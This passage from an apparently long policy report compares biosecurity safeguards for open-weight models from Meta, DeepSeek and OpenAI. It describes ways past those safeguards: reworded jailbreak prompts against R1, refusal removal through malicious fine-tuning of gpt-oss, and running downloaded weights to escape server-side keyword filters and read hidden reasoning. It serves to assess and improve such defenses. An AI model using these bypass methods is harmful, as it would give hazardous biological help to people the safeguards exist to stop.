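On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to its change log, the prescribed response to critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to high risk changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now release a high-risk model if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

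Meta also changed the main test for the two upper levels from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models should meet the new test, because a model can contribute to a plot that might have succeeded some other way. Meta's rules therefore now cover more models but restrict those models less. That trade-off is sensible for a hosted model, but whether it is sensible for published weights depends almost entirely on safeguards inside the model.

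The new framework treats open-weight models differently and addresses the complaint about Llama 3.1. Meta measures a model's capabilities before applying safeguards. If it is considering releasing the weights, it also commits to training the model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that a hostile user could do with it. OpenAI had already done something similar with gpt-oss. When Meta then tests its safeguards, it must assume that some users will be able to change the model's behaviour through further training.

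Applied strictly, these rules would seem to prevent Meta from publishing any model that is high-risk before safeguards, because users can retrain a published model and Casper and colleagues concluded that no safeguard can withstand enough retraining. But the framework leaves Meta room for judgement, since it requires safeguards to resist only attacks that are "realistic" in the circumstances. Its example of a numerical standard is also not very demanding. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models refuse hazardous biological questions, a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks on its safeguards. A model could therefore meet the second threshold while giving unsafe answers to more than half the questions. Meta says it may set higher thresholds where the risk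 is greater.

The framework leaves the decision to Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Outside experts take part "where appropriate". SecureBio's rules for its own testing call for much more independence.

Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, closed or open, covering its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It commits to updating the report if it later publishes the weights of a model it had only hosted. If Meta keeps these promises, outsiders will no longer have to infer from a technical paper which version it tested.

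### From Llama to Muse

Meta's first models under the new rules were not open-weight. Muse Spark, introduced in April 2026, ran inside the company's Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described protections at every stage, from filtering the training data to monitoring live traffic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had signaled a more selective policy in an earlier letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

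In 2024, Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that, without safeguards, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the high-risk threshold for chemistry and biology. Meta released the model through servers it controlled, after concluding that several layers of protection had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The two assessments used different methods, so they don't measure a trend precisely, but Gopal and colleagues' prediction about more capable models looks much stronger than it did in 2023.

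Meta returned to publishing weights in August, when it released a small model. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, puts its chemical and biological risk in the lowest of the framework's three bands. The same month, ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had renewed his commitment to openness. But when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, one of its best models, at the start of September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

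On 15 October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3 model. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise considerations of their own, and that the model met the thresholds for release under what it now calls its Superintelligence Scaling Framework. For details, Meta refers readers to the model card and to a full evaluation report, which it says will be "available soon".

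It matters how the model met those thresholds. Meta may have given it extra training in biology and found that even an altered copy would stay below high risk. The release decision would then rest on the limits of the model's abilities, which should still hold after publication. Alternatively, the model may have met the thresholds only because Meta counted its refusals, a kind of safeguard that did not survive in the altered Llama 2. The announcement mentions both strong safeguards and satisfactory thresholds but does not explain which of them the decision was based on. Meta released the weights before the full report, so people could download the model before they could read all the evidence for releasing it.

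A model's large size is less of a barrier to running it privately than it used to be. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open will run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a user with enough money can avoid commercial hosts and their filters. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called it the strongest American open model by a wide margin but judged that it still trailed the best Chinese ones. This is a reason to think its marginal risk is lower, since a malicious user already had alternatives.

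### How Meta's responses compare with the advice

The table applies the classification to Meta's record as a whole. "Unknown" marks measures on which Meta's public statements are too general to classify.

| Advice | Meta's response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Adopted | Uplift study for Llama 3, red teaming for Llama 4, threshold assessments for Muse |
| Test modified versions | Partly adopted | A commitment since April 2026; the Center for AI Policy found no sign of it for Llama 3.1 |
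| Use outside testers | Partly adopted | Specialists helped design the Llama 3 study and check its results, but Meta drew the conclusions |
| Remove hazardous training data | Unknown | Meta filters training data, without specifying what it removes in biology |
| Train refusals | Adopted | Present in Llama 2, with additional training for Muse Spark Open |
| Filter and monitor use | Adopted for hosted models, inapplicable to downloaded copies | Meta monitors traffic on its own services |
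| Release in stages | Partly adopted | Muse Spark was a hosted model for six months before an open version appeared |
| Withhold weights above a threshold | Partly adopted | "Do not release" in 2025, release with sufficient safeguards since 2026 |
| Sign the EU Code of Practice | Declined with reasons | Meta objected to legal uncertainty and to the Code's scope |

Meta refused to sign the EU Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued publicly that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. He objected to the regulation in general, not to biological testing. Meta is still bound by the Act, so it would need to show by some other means that its most advanced models comply.

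The entry for staged release is the most debatable. The six months of hosted use fit the advice, but Meta also had commercial reasons to hold back the weights of its best model for a while. It has not committed to hosting every future model before publishing the weights, and it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on the day it announced the model.

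## What safeguards came with DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 with a paper that contained very little about safety. The company had trained the model to avoid harmful answers, and months later it described a filter that it runs on its own service. Downloaded copies of R1 include the training but not the filter. DeepSeek's figures for the two safeguards became public only after the journal Nature had reviewed the paper, which it published that September.

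### The January release

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of steps before its final answer. The first version of the company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is mostly about how DeepSeek trained it to do this. The company trained an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in several stages, the last of which rewarded it for being helpful and harmless. DeepSeek judged helpfulness by the final answer alone, but judged harmlessness by the reasoning as well. This matters because a model's reasoning can contain dangerous information even when its final answer is a refusal.

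DeepSeek reported no test of whether this training worked. It mentioned only a side effect, which was a lower score on a Chinese test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7 percent, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with the same base, scored 68.0. DeepSeek said that R1 tended to refuse certain questions after its safety training and could otherwise have scored above 70 percent. A model that refuses general-knowledge questions won't necessarily refuse dangerous biological ones. DeepSeek's plans for future work included improving R1 at software engineering and addressing its mixing of languages, but did not cover safety.

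DeepSeek published R1 together with seven other models, none of which went through the harmlessness stage. One of them, R1-Zero, was a research model that the company had rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. The other six were smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on examples prepared with R1. One of the six started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning may have accidentally weakened its safety training. DeepSeek's later safety report has results for R1 and V3 but not for these seven models.

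DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people use and change the model for almost any purpose. Meta's licence, by contrast, prohibited some uses.

### What changed during peer review

Nature published its version of the paper on 17 September 2025, when people had already downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without this kind of openness it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

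Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) include a statement on ethics and safety in the published version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They acknowledge that people can manipulate R1 into producing dangerous content, and that its reasoning ability can make a harmful plan more practical. They also warn that further training of a public model could compromise its built-in protections. They rate R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and the safety of R1 with the filter as superior.

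The warning about further training is about the same problem that Esvelt and colleagues wanted developers to measure before release, but DeepSeek did not report measuring it. The full safety report, which also appears in an expanded version of the company's original paper, has five parts: a description of the filter, results on six public benchmarks, an in-house test, a version of that test in 50 languages, and a test of attempts to bypass the safeguards. All five concern R1 as DeepSeek released it, without further training.

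DeepSeek must also have done some of this work after the release, because it compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and collected some of the benchmark results in April. The company may have run earlier tests and kept them private, but a business deciding in January whether to offer R1 to its customers had no published safety results to consult.

### How the filter works

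The filter on DeepSeek's service works in two steps. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords and flags the conversation if any match. It then sends the flagged conversation and a set of written rules to DeepSeek-V3, which checks R1's answer against the rules. The service can withdraw an answer that breaks a rule. The filter depends heavily on the keyword list because V3 reviews only flagged conversations.

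The filter's rules cover dangerous technology, as well as profanity, lottery predictions, false medical advice and compliance with local policies. The filter has some bearing on biology, since one rule forbids help with making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals. SecureBio recommends distinguishing verified scientists from the general public, but the filter doesn't do this.

The filter does not come with the weights. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service build a similar system, and it published its review rules in full, which they can use as a template. They would have to write their own keyword list. Since V3 is also an open-weight model, a hosting company could run it alongside R1 on its own servers and rebuild most of the filter.

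This advice is useful to honest companies, and it resembles the warnings that the EU's Code of Practice encourages open-weight developers to give businesses. DeepSeek gave it late; the January paper contained nothing similar. The advice also can't stop someone from running R1 privately to get dangerous answers.

### What the in-house test found

For its own test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories of harm, then translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. It counted an answer as safe if it was relevant, acknowledged the ethical risks and gave suitable warnings, and it counted refusals separately. In a sample that DeepSeek checked, GPT-4o's grades matched human grades more than 95 percent of the time.

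Without the filter, 25.2 percent of R1's answers were unsafe. With it, the figure was 8.5 percent. Out of every thousand answers, that works out as follows:

| Version of R1 | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 252 | 56 | 692 |
| With the filter | 85 | 273 | 642 |

The filter therefore reduced unsafe answers by 167, or about two-thirds. Refusals rose by 217, so the service also lost about 50 safe answers per thousand. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a public chatbot, but people who download R1 get the version in the first row, which does not have the filter.

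On this test, R1 without its filter was slightly less safe than GPT-4o, which gave 220 unsafe answers per thousand, and much less safe than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (107) and OpenAI's o1 (90). These comparisons favor the hosted models, because DeepSeek's results for them include any filters their owners run. V3 without a filter is a fairer comparison because it shares R1's base. It gave 176 unsafe answers per thousand. The way DeepSeek turned that base into a reasoning model seems to have made its answers less safe.

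The filter made the largest difference to questions about illegal activity, a broad group that includes violence and terrorism, where it cut the share of unsafe responses from 28.9 to 6.6 percent. Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate in this group of any model DeepSeek tested, so DeepSeek's statement that R1 handled the group exceptionally well fairly describes only the filtered version.

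When DeepSeek reworded the questions to get around R1's refusals, the share of unsafe responses rose to 85.9 percent without the filter. With the filter, it fell to 4.3 percent because the service rejected most of the requests. DeepSeek concluded that open models are more exposed to such attempts than closed ones because they lack the filter. This is the strongest evidence in the report that R1's safety depended mainly on a protection that DeepSeek could not publish with the model.

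*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post by an AI governance researcher, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it is entirely static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new weaknesses. DeepSeek used more than 2,000 different wordings, but it prepared them in advance and paired them with questions at random. Someone who adapted each attempt to the model's last answer might succeed more often, and retraining the model would change which requests it refuses.

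### HarmBench and the copyright explanation

R1's worst result on the public benchmarks came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to compare models. R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 without the filter and 89.3 with it, where a higher score is safer. DeepSeek attributed the poor performance to R1's failure to refuse questions about intellectual property, such as requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

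R1's failures on copyright questions, which hardly matter for biosecurity, can't fully explain its low score. Those questions make up about a quarter of HarmBench's text questions. If DeepSeek used the full set, failing all of them would have lowered R1's score by only about 25 points, but it lost 65. V3 scored 67.0 without the filter, almost twice R1's score.

R1's written reasoning accounts for part of the difference. When DeepSeek graded only the final answers, the score without the filter rose from 35.0 to 58.0. In many cases, then, R1 wrote something unacceptable in its reasoning before giving an acceptable final answer. A hosted service can hide the reasoning from its users, but someone who runs R1 on their own computer can read all of it.

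DeepSeek also graded HarmBench answers with GPT-4o because it found that the smaller model normally used for grading was unreliable. This was probably an improvement, but it means other researchers' HarmBench results for R1 aren't directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

### Did DeepSeek test for biological weapons?

DeepSeek's written description of its 28 categories mentions terrorism, drug manufacturing, cybercrime and poaching, but not biological weapons. Some questions may still have concerned biological weapons, perhaps under terrorism, but there would have been few of them, since each category had only 40 questions across both languages. DeepSeek published results only for four broad groups of categories, so the results don't show how R1 responded to questions about biological weapons. HarmBench includes chemical and biological items, but DeepSeek published only a total score for it.

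Even a separate biological score would not have measured uplift, which Meta's study of Llama 3 did measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed an uplift trial only for Anthropic. It listed none for DeepSeek, Meta or OpenAI, but Meta and OpenAI had both published uplift studies of older models, so the comparison seems to cover only recent work.

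### What Anthropic reported about DeepSeek and bioweapons

The best-known claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, in an interview on 5 February 2025 with *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done the worst of basically any model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating such information.

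Amodei gave no figures and did not name the version of the model. He also did not say whether Anthropic had used DeepSeek's own service or run the weights itself, which would have bypassed any filter on that service. He had an interest in the matter, since he was arguing in the same interview for tighter controls on chip sales to China. But he said that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", and that they might become so later that year or the next.

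People often confuse this claim with the results of a test that Cisco, the networking company, ran with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and published on 31 January, according to Fortune (2025). Cisco tried to get around R1's safeguards on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench and succeeded every time. The requests covered many kinds of harm, including cybercrime and misinformation, so the 100 percent figure is not specific to bioweapons. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly, at 96 percent. DeepSeek later gave a figure of 85.9 percent for R1 without its filter, which makes Cisco's finding plausible whether or not Amodei's claim is right.

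Anthropic (2025) was more specific in a later submission to the White House, dated 6 March. It named R1 and wrote that the model had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording showed clear malicious intent. The company added that DeepSeek itself did not show capabilities directly relevant to national security.

In written answers to a congressional committee in September, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reported test results for R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Anthropic had given the model 24 expert-level questions that specialists rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4, while two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. R1-0528 performed about the same as the original R1 on Anthropic's biodefense tests, and Clark wrote that the R1 models did not create materially new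 national security risks.

These numbers support a milder version of Amodei's claim. R1-0528 refused far less often than Claude, but it did refuse some questions, and the Claude models answered about half. The test was also small, and the company that ran it was comparing a rival's product with its own. Refusal counts also don't show whether the answers were correct. A model that answered every question, mostly incorrectly, would score badly on this test but be of little use to an attacker.

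The two companies' results are nevertheless consistent. Anthropic found that R1 seldom refused dangerous biological questions, and DeepSeek found that R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers more often than most of the models in its comparison. By Anthropic's account, R1 was tolerable in early 2025 because it lacked the knowledge to pose a serious threat. That reassurance applies only to models about as capable as R1. OpenAI later used R1 as one of the baselines for judging gpt-oss, and US government testers have since examined DeepSeek's models themselves.

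### What DeepSeek promised, and what advice it received

Clark also wrote that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American developers, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities, and had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before release. Clark sent these answers on 10 September 2025, a week before Nature published its version of the R1 paper. The safety report filled part of the gap, but it did not commit DeepSeek to testing future models or to withholding the weights of one that proved too capable.

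Clark went further and claimed that DeepSeek had made no public commitment to the basics of responsible development. But in December 2024, a month before it released R1, DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for safety before release. DeepSeek may well have tested R1 for safety, but outsiders could not check this from its January paper.

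Asked in the interview with Schneider what he would tell DeepSeek, Amodei said his first hope was that its engineers would come to work in the United States. He also advised the company to take concerns about AI safety seriously, including misuse, and said he would be happy to see it copy Anthropic's safety methods. He didn't ask for a particular test or safeguard, so it is hard to judge whether DeepSeek followed the advice.

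Anthropic addressed its more concrete proposals to the US government. It asked the White House to build the capacity to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, and Clark urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needed to overtake American developers. DeepSeek could not be expected to adopt either proposal. Nature's reviewers had more success, perhaps because they dealt with the company directly and it wanted their approval. DeepSeek supplied the clarifications they requested, but only after millions of people had downloaded the model.

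The table classifies DeepSeek's public record on R1. It doesn't cover the company's later models.

| Advice | DeepSeek's response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | No public response | No safety results in the January paper, and at least some of the later tests took place after the release |
| Test modified versions | No public response | DeepSeek warned that further training could compromise R1's protections but reported no test of this |
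| Use outside testers | Partly adopted | Nature's reviewers examined the paper, and an independent platform supplied some benchmark scores, but neither was a biological investigation before release |
| Remove hazardous training data | Unknown | DeepSeek described the kinds of data it used but did not publish the data |
| Train refusals | Adopted for R1 | The last stage of training rewarded harmlessness, but R1-Zero did not go through it |
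| Filter and monitor use | Adopted for DeepSeek's own service, inapplicable to downloaded copies | DeepSeek advises other companies that host R1 to build a similar filter |
| Withhold weights above a threshold | No public response | Clark reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had no published framework for safe development |

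## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as useful as possible to someone planning a biological attack. The altered copy answered dangerous questions freely and did well on several biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it did not reach High capability, the company's threshold for serious biological risk. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek had reported a test like this for Llama or R1.

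### Why OpenAI tested an altered copy

OpenAI's paper on the experiment, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), criticised how developers usually estimated the harm from an open-weight release. Developers reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, and the paper cites Meta's report on Llama 3 as an example. Those figures describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it. The Center for AI Policy had made much the same complaint about Llama 3.1 a year earlier.

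OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had long held this view, and that a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. It also knew that it could not correct a mistake after release. When the company postponed the release in July for more safety tests, Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)), meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it regularly does with hosted ones.

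The High threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful additional help that enables them to create known biological threats. The definition doesn't cover helping experts or inventing new threats.

OpenAI can release a hosted model that reaches High if it adds enough safeguards. In July 2025 it did this with ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks online, which it treated as High as a precaution. Most of those safeguards run on OpenAI's servers and would not be available for gpt-oss, so a High result would have been a much stronger reason not to publish the weights.

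OpenAI asked whether a skilled, well-funded adversary could bring gpt-oss-120b to High (absolute risk) and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general (marginal risk). In a parallel cybersecurity experiment, an altered copy also stayed below High.

### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

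Assuming such a capable attacker is consistent with the High threshold's focus on novices, because the person who alters a model and the person who uses it can be different people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, points out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. OpenAI was in effect asking how much a novice would gain from a model that experts had prepared.

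The attacker's assumed budget is large compared with the cost of training gpt-oss itself. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $4.2 million at a rental price of two dollars an hour, so the attacker might be able to afford a training run of that length. But building the model also required earlier research, data and trial runs, which the imagined attacker lacks.

The assumptions still exclude some plausible cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's method. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights (METR, 2025). Someone else could then start from a model that already knew much more biology. OpenAI considered this case outside the scope of the study, although open weights are meant to allow this kind of retraining and sharing.

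OpenAI used a method it calls malicious fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals and to make it better at the parts of biology that matter for an attack. It tested one copy without refusals and another that was also trained in biology, and published neither. As expected after the Llama 2 hackathon, the copy without refusals complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI did not repeat the exercise on the smaller gpt-oss model, which is less capable.

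### What the biology tests measure

All the tests consist of written questions, and nobody did any laboratory work. OpenAI's internal tests and the virology test supplied by SecureBio have human baselines, which are biologists' scores on the same or similar questions.

| Test | What it measures | Human baseline | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol debugging | Finding and correcting an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% (median expert: 42%) | Below both figures |
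| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures, where the answer depends on hands-on experience | 36.4% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Knowing things that people normally learn by working in the field | 80% for the experts' consensus (80th-percentile expert: 63%) | Between the two figures |
| Virology troubleshooting | Working out what went wrong in a virology experiment | 40% for the average expert | Above |
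| Long-form threat questions | Giving accurate answers to openly hazardous questions | About 20% | Above |

The meaning of "expert level" varies by row. In virology, a model only has to beat the average expert, while on TroubleshootingBench it has to beat the 80th percentile of experts. For tacit knowledge, the consensus baseline is the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than a typical member's, because people tend to make different mistakes. This helps explain why the consensus scored 80 percent when an expert at the 80th percentile scored only 63 percent.

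The 54 percent baseline for protocol debugging came from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's paper describes it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it a consensus. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, since every model OpenAI tested also scored below the median expert.

The virology comparison is less exact because the experts and the model did not answer quite the same questions. SecureBio designed the original questions around laboratory images, but gpt-oss can't process images, so it took a text-only version. SecureBio also updated the test, and the average expert scored 22 percent on the newer set. A model that beats the experts' scores has still done well on difficult questions.

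OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, which it first used in this study, as a second check on protocol debugging. A model may have seen published procedures, or discussions of their common problems, during training, so biologists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described realistic mistakes. Twelve other experts supplied the human scores.

### How the altered model scored

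OpenAI mainly compared the altered copy with o3, a hosted model that it had released earlier in 2025 and judged to be below High. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model by other means. According to Wallace and colleagues, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on every other internal biology test. In the model card, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so small differences are expected, and one point is too little to matter.

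Scores changed most on the long-form questions. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the approximate expert baseline. The researchers attribute the improvement across the biology tests partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded a perfect safety result on the long-form questions, even though the weights probably already contained most of the knowledge needed to answer them.

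The model's main weakness was protocol debugging, where early experiments showed it lagged furthest behind experts. OpenAI gave it additional training aimed at that skill, but it still fell short. This result is more informative than a low score from a model without this training, because OpenAI had a clear target and good means of reaching it. OpenAI also used more computing power on the tacit-knowledge test, taking the model's most common answer over several attempts, but the score did not improve.

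In SecureBio's testing, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average across four automated tests, including the virology one. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, even when R1-0528 could search the web. SecureBio also gave the models longer tasks and had people probe them by hand. OpenAI reports that, taking all this work together, SecureBio found the altered model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

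Two newer Chinese open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI tested them itself. It found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss except on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models, with or without the fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them.

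### Why the Safety Advisory Group decided it was below High

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training methods.

Much of the argument relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High, and the altered gpt-oss was generally no better, so it should be below High too. The poor scores on protocol debugging support the same conclusion more directly, because a novice's experiments will often fail and a model that can't work out why is of limited help then.

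OpenAI would therefore have had a much harder time explaining why gpt-oss was not High if o3 or gpt-oss had passed the protocol debugging test. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except protocol debugging. (METR presumably used the lower baseline for tacit knowledge, since no model beat the consensus baseline.) Brent and McKelvey later criticised the industry for relying too heavily on the idea that practical laboratory skill is a barrier, and OpenAI's case for gpt-oss depends on a version of that idea. But OpenAI at least measured how well the model could help with practical problems, instead of assuming that it couldn't.

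Outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. The company told METR that it decides whether a model has reached High through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR asked OpenAI to open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future.

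Wallace and colleagues were careful not to present their paper as the final decision on risk, writing that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. In its abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This claim concerns marginal risk, so someone could accept it and still worry about what gpt-oss and similar models can do.

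### How far the results support that conclusion

OpenAI's scores show what its researchers achieved with the methods and data they had, so they are a minimum for what an attacker might achieve. Tse and colleagues say tests like this give a tighter upper bound on a model's worst behaviour than ordinary questioning does, but that is true only if the testers are at least as good at altering the model as any later attacker.

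Few attackers in August 2025 would have been as skilled as OpenAI, which makes the estimate more cautious. But the researchers acknowledged that their training dataset was small and did not cover all the relevant skills. They also gave the model only simple software to work with, and said that restoring material they had filtered out before training might have improved the model further. These limits tend to make gpt-oss look safer than it is.

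The balance also changes with time, because OpenAI ran its experiment once and anyone can keep working on the published weights with methods and data that didn't exist in 2025. The AI Safety Institute had recommended a margin of safety for this reason. OpenAI keeps its thresholds private, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it left one.

#### Questions in place of people

Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and only the long-form questions made the released model refuse often. Using stand-ins is sensible because a realistic test of an attack would itself be dangerous, but it could bias the result in either direction. A model might look more dangerous than it is if it scores well on written questions but can't guide a real person through months of laboratory work. It might also be more dangerous than its scores suggest, because it could help with a step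 that the tests don't cover.

Comparing the model with experts is a more specific problem, because High capability is about how much a model helps novices, and a model can help a novice without outperforming an expert. Someone who could solve almost none of the debugging problems alone might gain a lot from a model that solved a third of them. They might also be misled by wrong answers they couldn't recognise. The scores don't show which effect would be larger, so "below expert level" is weaker evidence of "below High" than it first appears.

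An uplift study would have addressed the question more directly. Meta ran one for Llama 3 but apparently left the model's refusals in place, while OpenAI removed the refusals but had no novices use the model. Having novices use a model without refusals would have come closer to measuring what the High threshold describes, but it would also have given volunteers a model that its developer had deliberately made more dangerous. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests across the field are from estimating real-world risk.

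#### Unaltered rivals

OpenAI did not fine-tune R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking or Kimi K2. On its internal tests, it worked around their refusals where necessary but did not give them web access, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss had. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to the other models. This strengthens OpenAI's claim that the release added little, because the other models scored close to gpt-oss even with these disadvantages.

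The study gives no worst-case estimate for the other open models. That doesn't affect whether gpt-oss could reach High, since the threshold doesn't depend on what other open models can do.

#### The choice of o3 as the ceiling

The paper compares gpt-oss with only one closed model, o3. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, o3 was no longer its most capable model in biology, and the company had been treating ChatGPT Agent as High for nearly three weeks. The comparison shows that gpt-oss was generally no better than a model below the High threshold, but not how far it was from one that OpenAI was already treating as above it.

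This probably makes the result look more reassuring than it should. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold. The altered gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the SecureBio tests, so if those tests are a good guide, it was close to the threshold too. And if OpenAI had rated o3 too low, it would have made the same mistake about gpt-oss. It was also uncertain where the threshold lay, because OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution, without definite proof. It didn't take the same precaution with gpt-oss, even though it could add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent after release but not to gpt-oss.

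Tse and colleagues argue instead that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a developer can't monitor or correct a model once it is published. They wrote this more than a year after the release. If OpenAI had applied such a rule, a model that roughly matched o3 on some tests might have been too close to the threshold to publish.

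#### Small tests

Wallace and colleagues warn that some scores are uncertain by several percentage points, which the small number of questions helps explain. If a model could solve 30 percent of all problems like those in TroubleshootingBench, it would usually score between 18 and 42 percent on a single attempt at 52 of them. That range includes the human baseline of 36.4 percent. Repeated attempts make the score more stable, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of questions.

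The baseline is also uncertain. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best person's score, and a different dozen biologists might have scored noticeably higher or lower. This uncertainty doesn't favour either conclusion, but it is a reason to trust results that recur across several tests, such as the weakness in debugging, more than a narrow gap on any one test.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do in August 2025 is fairly strong, because the largest flaw in that comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models. The evidence that no adversary of the assumed kind could bring it to High is weaker. It depends on an undisclosed threshold, a comparison model that was near that threshold, and tests that included no novices. It is still much better evidence than Meta had offered for Llama 3 or DeepSeek for R1,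 since OpenAI tested a copy fine-tuned to be dangerous and described the limits of its work.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

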